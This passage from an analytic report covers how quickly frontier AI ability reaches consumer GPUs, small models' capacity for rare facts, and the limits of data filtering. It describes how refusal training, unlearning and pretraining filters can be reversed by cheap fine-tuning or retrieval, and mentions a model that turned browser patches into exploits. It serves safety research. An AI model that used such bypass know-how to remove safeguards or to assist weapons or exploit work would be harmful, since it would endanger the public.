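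The defenders' head start was useful, but a fix doesn't protect people until it reaches their computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which the developers had published but not yet sent to users, into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A few months' warning helps most where defenders can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix within that time.

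### From the frontier to one gaming card

The best measurement of how long frontier ability takes to reach a home computer is Epoch AI's, from August 2025. Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time, assuming about 4 bits per parameter and setting aside memory for an 8,000-token conversation and the supporting software. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB card that was the best available until early 2025, and 40 billion for its 32 GB successor, the RTX 5090. Epoch then drew one trend line through the scores of the best models under the limit and another through the scores of the best models overall, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

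| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74%. Epoch concluded that a home user with a graphics card costing under $2,500 could run a model that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

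Epoch also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The table is consistent with this, as the lag is longest on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions, although voters there also reward a pleasing style as well as a correct answer. Even on LM Arena the gap was closing, since home-sized models were gaining about 125 points a year and frontier models about 80.

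The size limit also depends on how people use the model. Some models write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch estimates that this increases the memory needed for the conversation from about 6.6 GB to 15 GB. Under Epoch's other assumptions, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then have about 25 billion parameters instead of about 40 billion.

Epoch's list of its work on open models showed no repeat of this comparison by the end of October 2026, but its data from May allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and fits on a 32 GB graphics card at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch AI index, just above the leading Claude model of February 2025 (142.0) and just below OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 (147.3). That puts the lag at 10 to 12 months, towards the long end of the 2025 range. This is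 one rough data point, with an uncertainty range of about 141 to 151 for the Qwen score, but it gives no sign that the lag has shrunk to a few months.

Results on science questions are similar. Alibaba reports a score of 89.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026. The best frontier score in Epoch's 2025 data was 87%, in July, so on this test a model for home computers had passed the frontier of 13 months before. None of these comparisons measures the practical advice that would matter most for biological weapons, and factual knowledge may be harder to fit into a small model than reasoning ability.

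### How fast the required size falls

Puri calculated the tenfold yearly fall in required model size from a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 open models, which lists their average scores across six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given score and recorded the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. The tenfold fall was for an average score of 35%. The size also fell at the other score levels Puri examined, from 30% to 50%, and on each individual test.

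A tenfold fall in size is enough to bring a model from a server to a gaming card. But the highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the study describes fairly weak models catching up with other fairly weak models. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned many of them to the tests. The paper came out in January 2026, but its data are older because the leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The study is good evidence that the required size was falling quickly until then, but much weaker evidence that the size needed for the most advanced abilities of 2026 will fall at the same rate.

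### Why small models catch up

Training has changed the most. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for how much text to use when training a model of a given size to get the best result from a fixed amount of compute. Epoch finds that recent open models are trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than is optimal under that rule, and that the ratio of data to parameters has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Training a small model for this long is a less efficient use of training compute, but the model then takes little compute to run, which makes the longer training worthwhile for a developer who expects millions of people to use it.

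Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model answers a large set of questions and writes out its reasoning, and the developer trains the smaller model to produce similar text. The smaller model therefore learns from worked solutions, while ordinary web text often has only a final answer. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model from the same family, trained on answers from its much larger R1, that scored 62%. The number of parameters had hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from training.

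Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, also helps explain why small models follow the frontier so closely. Keeping the stronger model's weights secret doesn't prevent it, because a hosted service supplies the outputs to every paying customer. But the stronger model has to exist first, which tends to keep the small ones behind.

The other causes let a home computer get more out of a model. Quantization makes models smaller, and newer graphics cards can hold larger ones. Puri charts steady growth in the speed of MacBook chips, none of which fall under American export controls. Small models can also do better by reasoning longer before they answer or by using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

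Some of these causes will last longer than others. A developer can cut a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 only once, and going much lower damages the model. The top gaming card gained a third more memory from one generation to the next, a small part of a tenfold change. If the model size needed for a given ability keeps falling quickly, most of the drop will have to come from better training.

### A dated projection

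Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because its level of cyber ability can be dated to April 2026 and it has a score on Epoch's index. If the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch found for general ability also applied to breaking into computers, a model of that level would first fit on a 32 GB card between October 2026 and April 2027.

The early date has already passed without a home-sized model reaching Mythos Preview's level. In mid-October, the best open-weight model of any size was GLM-5.3, which needs 160 GB and scored five points lower than Mythos Preview.

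Puri's rate gives a separate estimate. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and a 32 GB card holds about 40 billion, so the required size has to fall by a factor of eight. If it falls tenfold every year:

months needed = 12 × log₁₀(320 ÷ 40) ≈ 11

GLM-5.3's ability would reach a gaming graphics card around the end of July 2027, counting from the release of its weights at the end of August 2026. Mythos Preview's slightly higher level would presumably take a little longer.

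| Assumption | Date on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|
| Six months after the frontier | October 2026 (did not happen) |
| Twelve months after the frontier | April 2027 |
| Required size falls tenfold a year from GLM-5.3 | End of July 2027, for GLM-5.3's level |
| Twenty-four months after the frontier | April 2028 |

The last row allows for the lag to a home computer doubling on realistic work, much as the lag to a download nearly doubles on private tests, but nobody has measured this. Long attacks also require the model to keep track of a lot of text, which takes up memory on a small graphics card. A date between spring 2027 and spring 2028 therefore seems more likely than an earlier one, though one unusually good release could bring it forward.

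This would still give defenders far less time than most large institutions take to replace old software. It would also be their second deadline, because attackers with access to servers have had GLM-5.3 since the end of August.

### What would break the trend

The trend depends on a fairly small number of companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. If Alibaba, Google, Meta and their competitors stopped publishing new weights, existing models would stay in circulation, but hobbyists would struggle to pay for training their successors. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a developer may hesitate over a dangerous ability, though perhaps only briefly.

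Closed developers could slow the spread by keeping their strongest models to themselves, since others can't train on answers they never see. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies already hold some models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. But this approach fails if an open developer reaches the same level independently, or if one capable model becomes public and others learn from it. Published estimates of the lag are measured from a frontier model's public release, so the lag behind the models companies keep internal is longer than those estimates.

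Small models may also reach a limit, because each parameter can store only so much and some abilities may need more facts than a 20 GB file can hold, however good the training. The first sign would be a home lag that grows on tests of obscure knowledge but stays the same on tests of reasoning. Ordinary benchmarks could fail to show this, because small and large models look alike once they all score around 90%.

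If closed frontier models improved twice as quickly and the lag stayed at a year, home models would fall further behind in ability. But an attacker needs a model good enough for a particular task, and that level of ability would still reach home computers a year after it first appeared. The wider gap would help defenders only if they had access to the stronger models and used them.

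## How much a small model can know

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. In tests, small models fall well short of this on facts that few documents mention, although their reasoning keeps improving. If they came close to that capacity, a laptop could store what the expert tutor described by Gopal and colleagues would need to know.

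### Measuring capacity with invented people

Nobody can count the facts in ordinary web text, or tell which ones a model has stored and which it has guessed. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by using invented people. Software picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, then wrote a short biography from them. One person's details don't help a model guess another's, so it can answer correctly only by storing the details.

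The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on the number of possible values. A birth city chosen from 200 possibilities takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 takes about 16. The facts about each person take 47.6 bits in total, not counting the name.

The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies of up to 10 million people. From the probability each model assigned to the correct answers, they worked out how much it must have stored. Capacity peaked at just over two bits per parameter whatever the model's shape, and no model exceeded 2.3. The models could also use what they had stored. After training on practice questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

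Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach a capacity of two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to one bit per parameter. An exposure is any sentence that states the fact, however worded, so one pass through Wikipedia might supply 1,000 exposures to the capital of the United States.

Junk text reduced capacity far more. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described other random people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The model's capacity for the useful facts, each shown 100 times, fell about twentyfold. The same amount of highly repetitive text did no harm, so the problem seems to be large numbers of facts that each appear only once or twice, as on much of the web. Putting a marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to about twofold.

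### The sum for eight billion parameters

For a model with 8 billion parameters, which runs easily on a good laptop, the sum is:

8 billion parameters × 2 bits = 16 billion bits, or 2 GB of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much textbooks contain by going through the catalogues of three large publishers. They concluded that all English-language textbooks would amount to at most 100,000 once the overlap was removed. At 160,000 words each, those textbooks would contain 16 billion words, and English Wikipedia adds 4.5 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model could hold all of it with 2 billion bits to spare.

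The last step is the weakest, because the paper gives no derivation for the figure of 14 billion bits, which implies about 0.7 bits per word. The paper's sample biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that rate, the library would need 18 billion bits and would no longer fit in the model. Textbooks use more words for explanation and repetition than those biographies do, so the estimate may well be right, but there is little room for error.

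Training conditions matter much more. The table below applies the paper's findings to a model with 8 billion parameters and to one with 30 billion, the top of the range for small local models. Both columns are extrapolations, because the experiments stopped at half a billion parameters.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 16 billion bits | 60 billion bits |
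| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 8 billion | 30 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, seven-eighths junk | About 0.8 | 6 billion | 23 billion |
| 1,000 exposures, no junk, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 5.6 billion | 21 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk, useful texts marked | 0.5 | 4 billion | 15 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 0.4 billion | 1.5 billion |

The smaller model has room for 14 billion bits only under the conditions in the first row. The 4-bit result looks bad for home users, who mostly run models at about that precision, but it comes from a single rounding method, which the researchers applied after training to models that already stored as much as they could. They suggest building the rounding into training, as Google now does for some of its models. They also found that rounding to 8 bits caused almost no loss. The small losses that Meta measured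 on common benchmarks are weak evidence about obscure facts, which such benchmarks seldom test.

A model may store a fact but fail to produce it when a user asks. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found that when each biography appeared in the training data in only one fixed wording, models could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. Many specialist facts appear in only one paper, with one wording. The model's parameters also have to hold grammar, reasoning and everything else the developer wants, and web text contains far more product listings and football results than virology.

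So the two-bit figure is best read as an upper limit, though one later estimate puts the limit at 3.6 bits per parameter. But the world's recorded facts go far beyond Wikipedia and textbooks. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

### Ability per parameter keeps rising

Skills such as reasoning and programming behave differently. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and estimated how the scores of such models would rise with size. For any other model, they could then work out how large a reference model would need to be to match it, and they called the ratio its density:

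density = size of the matching reference model ÷ actual size

A model's density is the size of the reference model it matches divided by its own size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. A study of 29 open models found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, and a later version of the study puts the figure at about 3.5 months. In February 2024, for example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral that was four months older.

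Doubling every 3.5 months amounts to about elevenfold growth a year. Puri found a similar rate, a tenfold yearly fall in required size, using different models and tests, which makes both results more believable.

However, the choice of tests matters, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Four of their five benchmarks cover logic, mathematics and programming, where a model can work out an answer using general methods. The fifth, MMLU, depends on knowledge, but its multiple-choice questions test academic material that many documents cover. None of the five measures whether a small model can recall something that appears in only a few documents.

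### Rare facts do not shrink

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026; not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu) set out to test how much a model can know. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem by reasoning, but reasoning can't produce the year in which a small town in Maine was founded. Such a fact is incompressible, meaning that a model has to store it to know it.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, which Li sorted using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't. The questions cover facts such as the composer of the *Enigma Variations* (tier 2), the founding year of a state park (tier 4), and the research field of a little-known computer scientist (tier 6). None of the six models could answer the questions in tier 7.

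Li scored 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

score in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. The fitted line gives 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 48% for 30 billion and 72% for 1 trillion. Size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores, though individual models can score far above or below the line.

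Li then checked whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If recall followed the Densing Law, they would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about two points a month for models of the same size.

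Two popular ways of improving models don't help a small model recall much more. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. This makes them faster, but Li found that recall depends on the total number of parameters, all of which the home user still has to store. Letting a model reason before it answers raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and didn't raise them at all on the hardest questions.

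Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who reran the first version of Li's study, thought its code was hasty and found that 9.4% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. They also found an undocumented scoring rule that inflated Li's estimates of how large closed models are. Li has since changed the scoring and dropped 89 of the questions.

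The finding about time held up in every check that Benjamin and Lawrence ran. But they objected to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because that law was never meant to cover recall of facts. They also think the law itself is suspect, but they don't explain why. I think they are right about what the law covers, and their reading fits both sets of results: developers have learned to get much more reasoning out of a small model, but not more rare facts.

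### What makes a fact rare

Li found that whether a model knows a fact depends on how many documents state it. Even when a subject is famous, most facts about it may rarely be written down. People mention a famous bridge thousands of times but seldom say when it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time on average and the founding year only 47% of the time.

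The same probably holds for technical subjects, where thousands of pages may explain what a class of chemicals does while only two papers report a particular measurement. However, Li's harder questions are about dates, places, artworks and computer scientists, and nobody has run the same test on laboratory science.

Small models also tend to make up answers. When Google's smaller Gemma models didn't know the answer to a hard question, they gave a wrong one 89% to 97% of the time instead of saying they didn't know. Many of these errors were about founding years, where any four-digit number in a believable range looks like an answer. Models can make the same mistake with quantities in a technical procedure, because a wrong number looks as plausible as the right one.

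### Training on textbooks

If junk text wastes a model's capacity, one remedy is to choose or write better text. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) introduced Phi-1, which writes Python code. Its developers trained it on about 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered code and about 1 billion tokens written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 beat almost all open models on two coding tests, although it was a tenth of their size and had learned from a hundredth as much text. The developers attributed this to the clear, self-contained and instructive nature of textbook-quality examples. But they also noticed many errors in the text written by GPT-3.5.

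Three months later, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method from programming to common sense and general knowledge. For Phi-1.5, the developers kept the earlier data and added about 20 billion tokens of machine-written text on 20,000 topics they had picked, an average of about a million tokens per topic. In Allen-Zhu and Li's terms, the model got many exposures to the central ideas of each topic, in varied wording and with little junk, but few or none to anything outside the list.

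*Phi-4 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model that still relied heavily on machine-written text, but its developers also filtered real documents, both to train on directly and to use as starting points for the machine-written text. They argue that machine-written text has an advantage over human writing because it can lead a model through a problem in small steps, whereas human authors often leave steps out.

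Microsoft's researchers reported that the Phi models were weak at recalling facts. Li's scores suggest that this weakness came more from their size than from their unusual training. Phi-4 has about 15 billion parameters and scored about as well as the line predicts for a model with 16 billion. The smaller Phi-3-mini scored like a model half its size. Textbook-style training made the Phi models better at using common knowledge, but there is no sign that it helped them store more rare facts.

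A model that writes textbooks can draw only on its training and the documents it is given, so anything else it adds is likely to be wrong. Machine-written textbooks are not hard to produce, however. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers used an open model with only 7 billion parameters to write text in the Phi style.

Real textbooks may also add less than expected. Research presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that further training on chemistry textbooks did not consistently improve open models' performance on hazardous chemistry, but training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) did. The models may have already learned most of what the textbooks contained, and the stronger model's answers may have shown them how to apply it. If so, distillation is more concerning than textbooks.

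### Where later small models stand

Most later developers mix machine-written text with a lot of ordinary web text. Li's results compare what several small models could recall with what a very large open model could.

| Model | Parameters | Tier 2 (common reference) | Tier 3 (specialised) | Tier 4 (obscure) | Tier 5 (deep) | Tier 6 (very rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 4 billion | 73% | 26% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
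| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 51% | 26% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 95% | 68% | 28% | 8% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 96% | 62% | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 97% | 84% | 49% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 99% | 68% | 34% | 13% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% |

A good laptop model is as reliable on common reference knowledge as a model at least fifty times its size. The small models start to fall behind at tier 3, and by tier 5 they lack most of the knowledge the large one has.

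Good training can apparently let a small model score like a typical model about twice its size, as Qwen3.5 27B did by matching a typical model of 55 billion parameters. But Meta's Llama 3 8B had already reached about the same ratio in 2024, and later models have not improved on it.

Li's test came before the small models of August 2026, such as Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B. The line predicts 47% to 48% for models of their size, and even doubling their effective size would add only about five points. This prediction is based on older models and could be wrong, but nothing in three years of releases suggests a sudden jump.

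### Looking things up

Retrieval, the obvious way around the limit, lets a model look up passages in a collection of documents while it answers, so the facts can be stored on a disk instead of in the parameters. A program first cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user asks a question, the program converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model with the question.

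A laptop can run a small model and retrieve facts from stored text without an internet connection. At about six bytes per word, the 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and textbooks in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate would take up roughly 120 GB and fit on an ordinary drive. Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts where a model's own memory fails.

Retrieval doesn't make a small model equal to a large one, because several things still have to go right:

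- **The collection has to contain the fact.** Someone must have written it down, and the user must have obtained the document. Choosing what to collect already takes some knowledge of the field.
- **The search has to find it.** A beginner may describe a problem in everyday words that don't resemble the specialist's description. A large model that already knows the subject can suggest better search terms.
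- **The passages have to fit in memory.** A conversation of 32,000 tokens has room for about 24,000 words, or 60 textbook pages, which is a tiny part of 100,000 textbooks.
- **The model has to understand what it finds.** It must notice when two sources disagree, or when a passage describes a different case from the user's, and it must fit pieces from several documents together.

The last of these mostly takes reasoning and common background knowledge, which small models are getting better at. Retrieval should therefore become more useful on home computers as these models improve, even if they never remember more. Retrieval also weakens data filtering, since a user can give the model the documents that were filtered out of its training data.

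This result complicates both the tutor view and the library view. A small model that depends on a collection of documents is much closer to a reader in a library than to an expert who knows the material from memory. But it reads quickly and can explain what it reads, which is the part of a tutor's work that a library could not supply.

### Which guidance needs rare facts

Most general explanations need only common facts. Many textbooks and thousands of web pages cover how an infection spreads, how a chemical reaction releases heat and how a computer network handles passwords. Small models can already explain such things well, so there is no point in relying on a knowledge limit to stop them.

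Tests of dangerous knowledge often measure this common layer. Research from 2025 tested Meta's Llama 3 family on a benchmark that uses harmless questions as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Scores rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to 85% at 405 billion. But Muse Glimmer, with only 30 billion parameters, scored 86.5% on a similar test. If these tests mainly covered rare facts, a model of that size should have scored poorly. A high score therefore shows that a small model has the common background, but not whether it has the details.

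Breaking into computers mostly requires reasoning about widely known facts. Programming languages and common kinds of software flaw are among the best-documented subjects on the web, and an attacker can give the model the code or manual for an unusual program. The model can also test its work, which exposes many wrong guesses. A small model's limited memory for facts therefore gives defenders little protection. Fraud and disinformation require even fewer rare facts, since they mainly take fluent writing and some information about the target.

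Practical work in biology and chemistry is different because a correct general plan still leaves many details to settle. Suppose a task needs ten separate facts, and getting one right doesn't change a model's chance of getting another right. At the 99% accuracy Gemma 4 31B reached in tier 2, a model would get all ten right about 90% of the time. At the 68% it reached in tier 3, that falls to 2%, compared with 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 97%. Users can look some facts up and correct some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But it shows how a model can seem well informed in conversation and still be a poor guide to a long procedure.

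Meta's comparison of Muse Glimmer with the larger Kimi K3 partly supports this division. The small model scored almost as well on biological facts and protocols, so most of the knowledge those tests cover is probably common enough for it to hold. The gap was wider on chemistry facts, perhaps because chemistry depends more on particular substances and values.

The small model's deficit in virology troubleshooting is harder to interpret, because troubleshooting takes both practical experience and reasoning, and small models should get better at reasoning. Retrieval can help with whatever part of that experience has been written down. Even a larger model would have to guess at the rest.

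## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a model

Data filtering can keep a narrow body of knowledge out of a model without much harm to its other abilities. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the most detailed public test of this method, and later studies have made it more precise and harder to reverse. But the computing needed to reverse it still costs very little for someone who has the missing texts.

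### Refusing and not knowing

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals, which leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that safety behaviour learned this way can be fragile. Further training undoes it quickly because the model has nothing new to learn and only has to stop refusing.

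Some researchers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that current methods fail after an attacker retrains the model for a few steps. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it has read a batch of text. The parameters that store knowledge of one subject are also used for other things, so deleting them would remove more than that subject.

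Filtering the training data keeps the knowledge out of the model's parameters, so an attacker has to teach it to the model from scratch. But only whoever trains the model can filter its data, and they have to decide what to remove before they know what the finished model can do.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens from a final selection with more scientific papers and practice questions.

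The first of the filter's two stages was a keyword search. A larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, went through about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects and picked out 6,178 technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing. Software then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. Nearly 92% of the web documents passed and needed no further checking.

In the second stage, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones to the training data. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish the unwanted subjects from ordinary biology. This stage was needed because the keyword search flagged too much. In a check that included web pages, the search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

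The main comparison was between a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter deleted everything the keywords flagged, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same with the web pages but used the classifier on the final selection, where it removed about half as many documents as the strong filter.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a proxy benchmark of harmless biology questions. They dropped the 32% of questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options.

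| Model | Web documents removed | Final-stage documents removed | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | | | 25% | 25% | |

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored no better than guessing, or barely better. On multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, possibly because models learn general tricks for spotting a likely answer. General ability hardly changed, and most of the weak filter's apparent gain there comes from a single reading test.

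The unfiltered model was itself weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full benchmark, and spent the rest of their budget on more filtering experiments. Their result is good evidence that filtering works on a model that would have known fairly little even without filtering, but nobody has published an equally open test on a model as capable as Muse Glimmer.

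The researchers then retrained the filtered models on papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Other safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best of those safeguards. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly disabled a rival safeguard. This matters because many people adapt open models for honest purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

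The researchers admit that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. It is about 0.06% of the model's original training data, and someone who can run a hundred training steps can usually run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard takes less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The protection therefore depends on how hard that text is to assemble, which is why the defenders stress that the research dataset and its tests cost $200,000.

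The filter didn't stop models from using the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had it. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes a forbidden subject, stopped them from using the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when a model was both retrained and given a relevant passage. The researchers supplied the right abstract, so the test leaves out the work of finding it.

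### Filtering words instead of documents

If a long article on farming contains one sentence about disease, a filter that deletes whole documents has to either lose the article or keep the sentence. Models can learn even from short fragments of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from occasional phrases in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens when training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training software then either hid them from the model or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

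They measured the result as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, hiding the medical tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for deleting whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same, but scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell slightly.

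The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. The classifier also has to be accurate, because even a small rise in its error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

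### Training against the subject

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a more successful addition to filtering. Their method filters out medical documents and then, once every 50 steps, runs ordinary training in reverse on some of them, adjusting the parameters to make the medical text less likely.

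They counted how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's skill at predicting medical papers.

| Parameters | Whole documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
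| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At 1 billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone. Most of the damage was in medicine. On the researchers' scale, the largest model's error rose by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general ones.

The amounts of text are tiny, however. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 160,000 words per textbook, the largest model needed about half a textbook to recover from document filtering and about ten textbooks to recover from suppression. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, so it could reach this mark before it had relearned much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed models scored lower than the document-filtered ones throughout a longer round of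 retraining, but by the end they did no worse than the token-filtered ones. Suppression's advantage over the best filtering may therefore be smaller than the factor of 20 suggests. These figures also cannot be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a much larger model and judged recovery by its answers to questions.

### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of restoring what a protein language model lacks when the missing data are easy to find. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of from sentences. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. The models are small and usually open-weight. Because they might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, some developers of biological models leave viral data out of training.

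The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering barely changed how well the models handled other proteins, but its effect on viral proteins grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, filtered models gained only 36% as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations as unfiltered ones. The researchers then retrained filtered models on the missing sequences until each could model viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

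| Parameters | Computing needed (billion billion operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The study gives the dollar figure for the largest model, and the others are calculated from the same hourly price. Between the last two sizes, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that trend continued, undoing the filter on a 30-billion-parameter model would cost about $500 to $800. This is a long extrapolation, and text models may behave differently, but one person could afford that amount.

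The study leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are in the public domain. Dangerous text would take more work to collect. But textbooks are also public and easy to find, so filtering them out of a model's training data gives little lasting protection.

### Ordinary science

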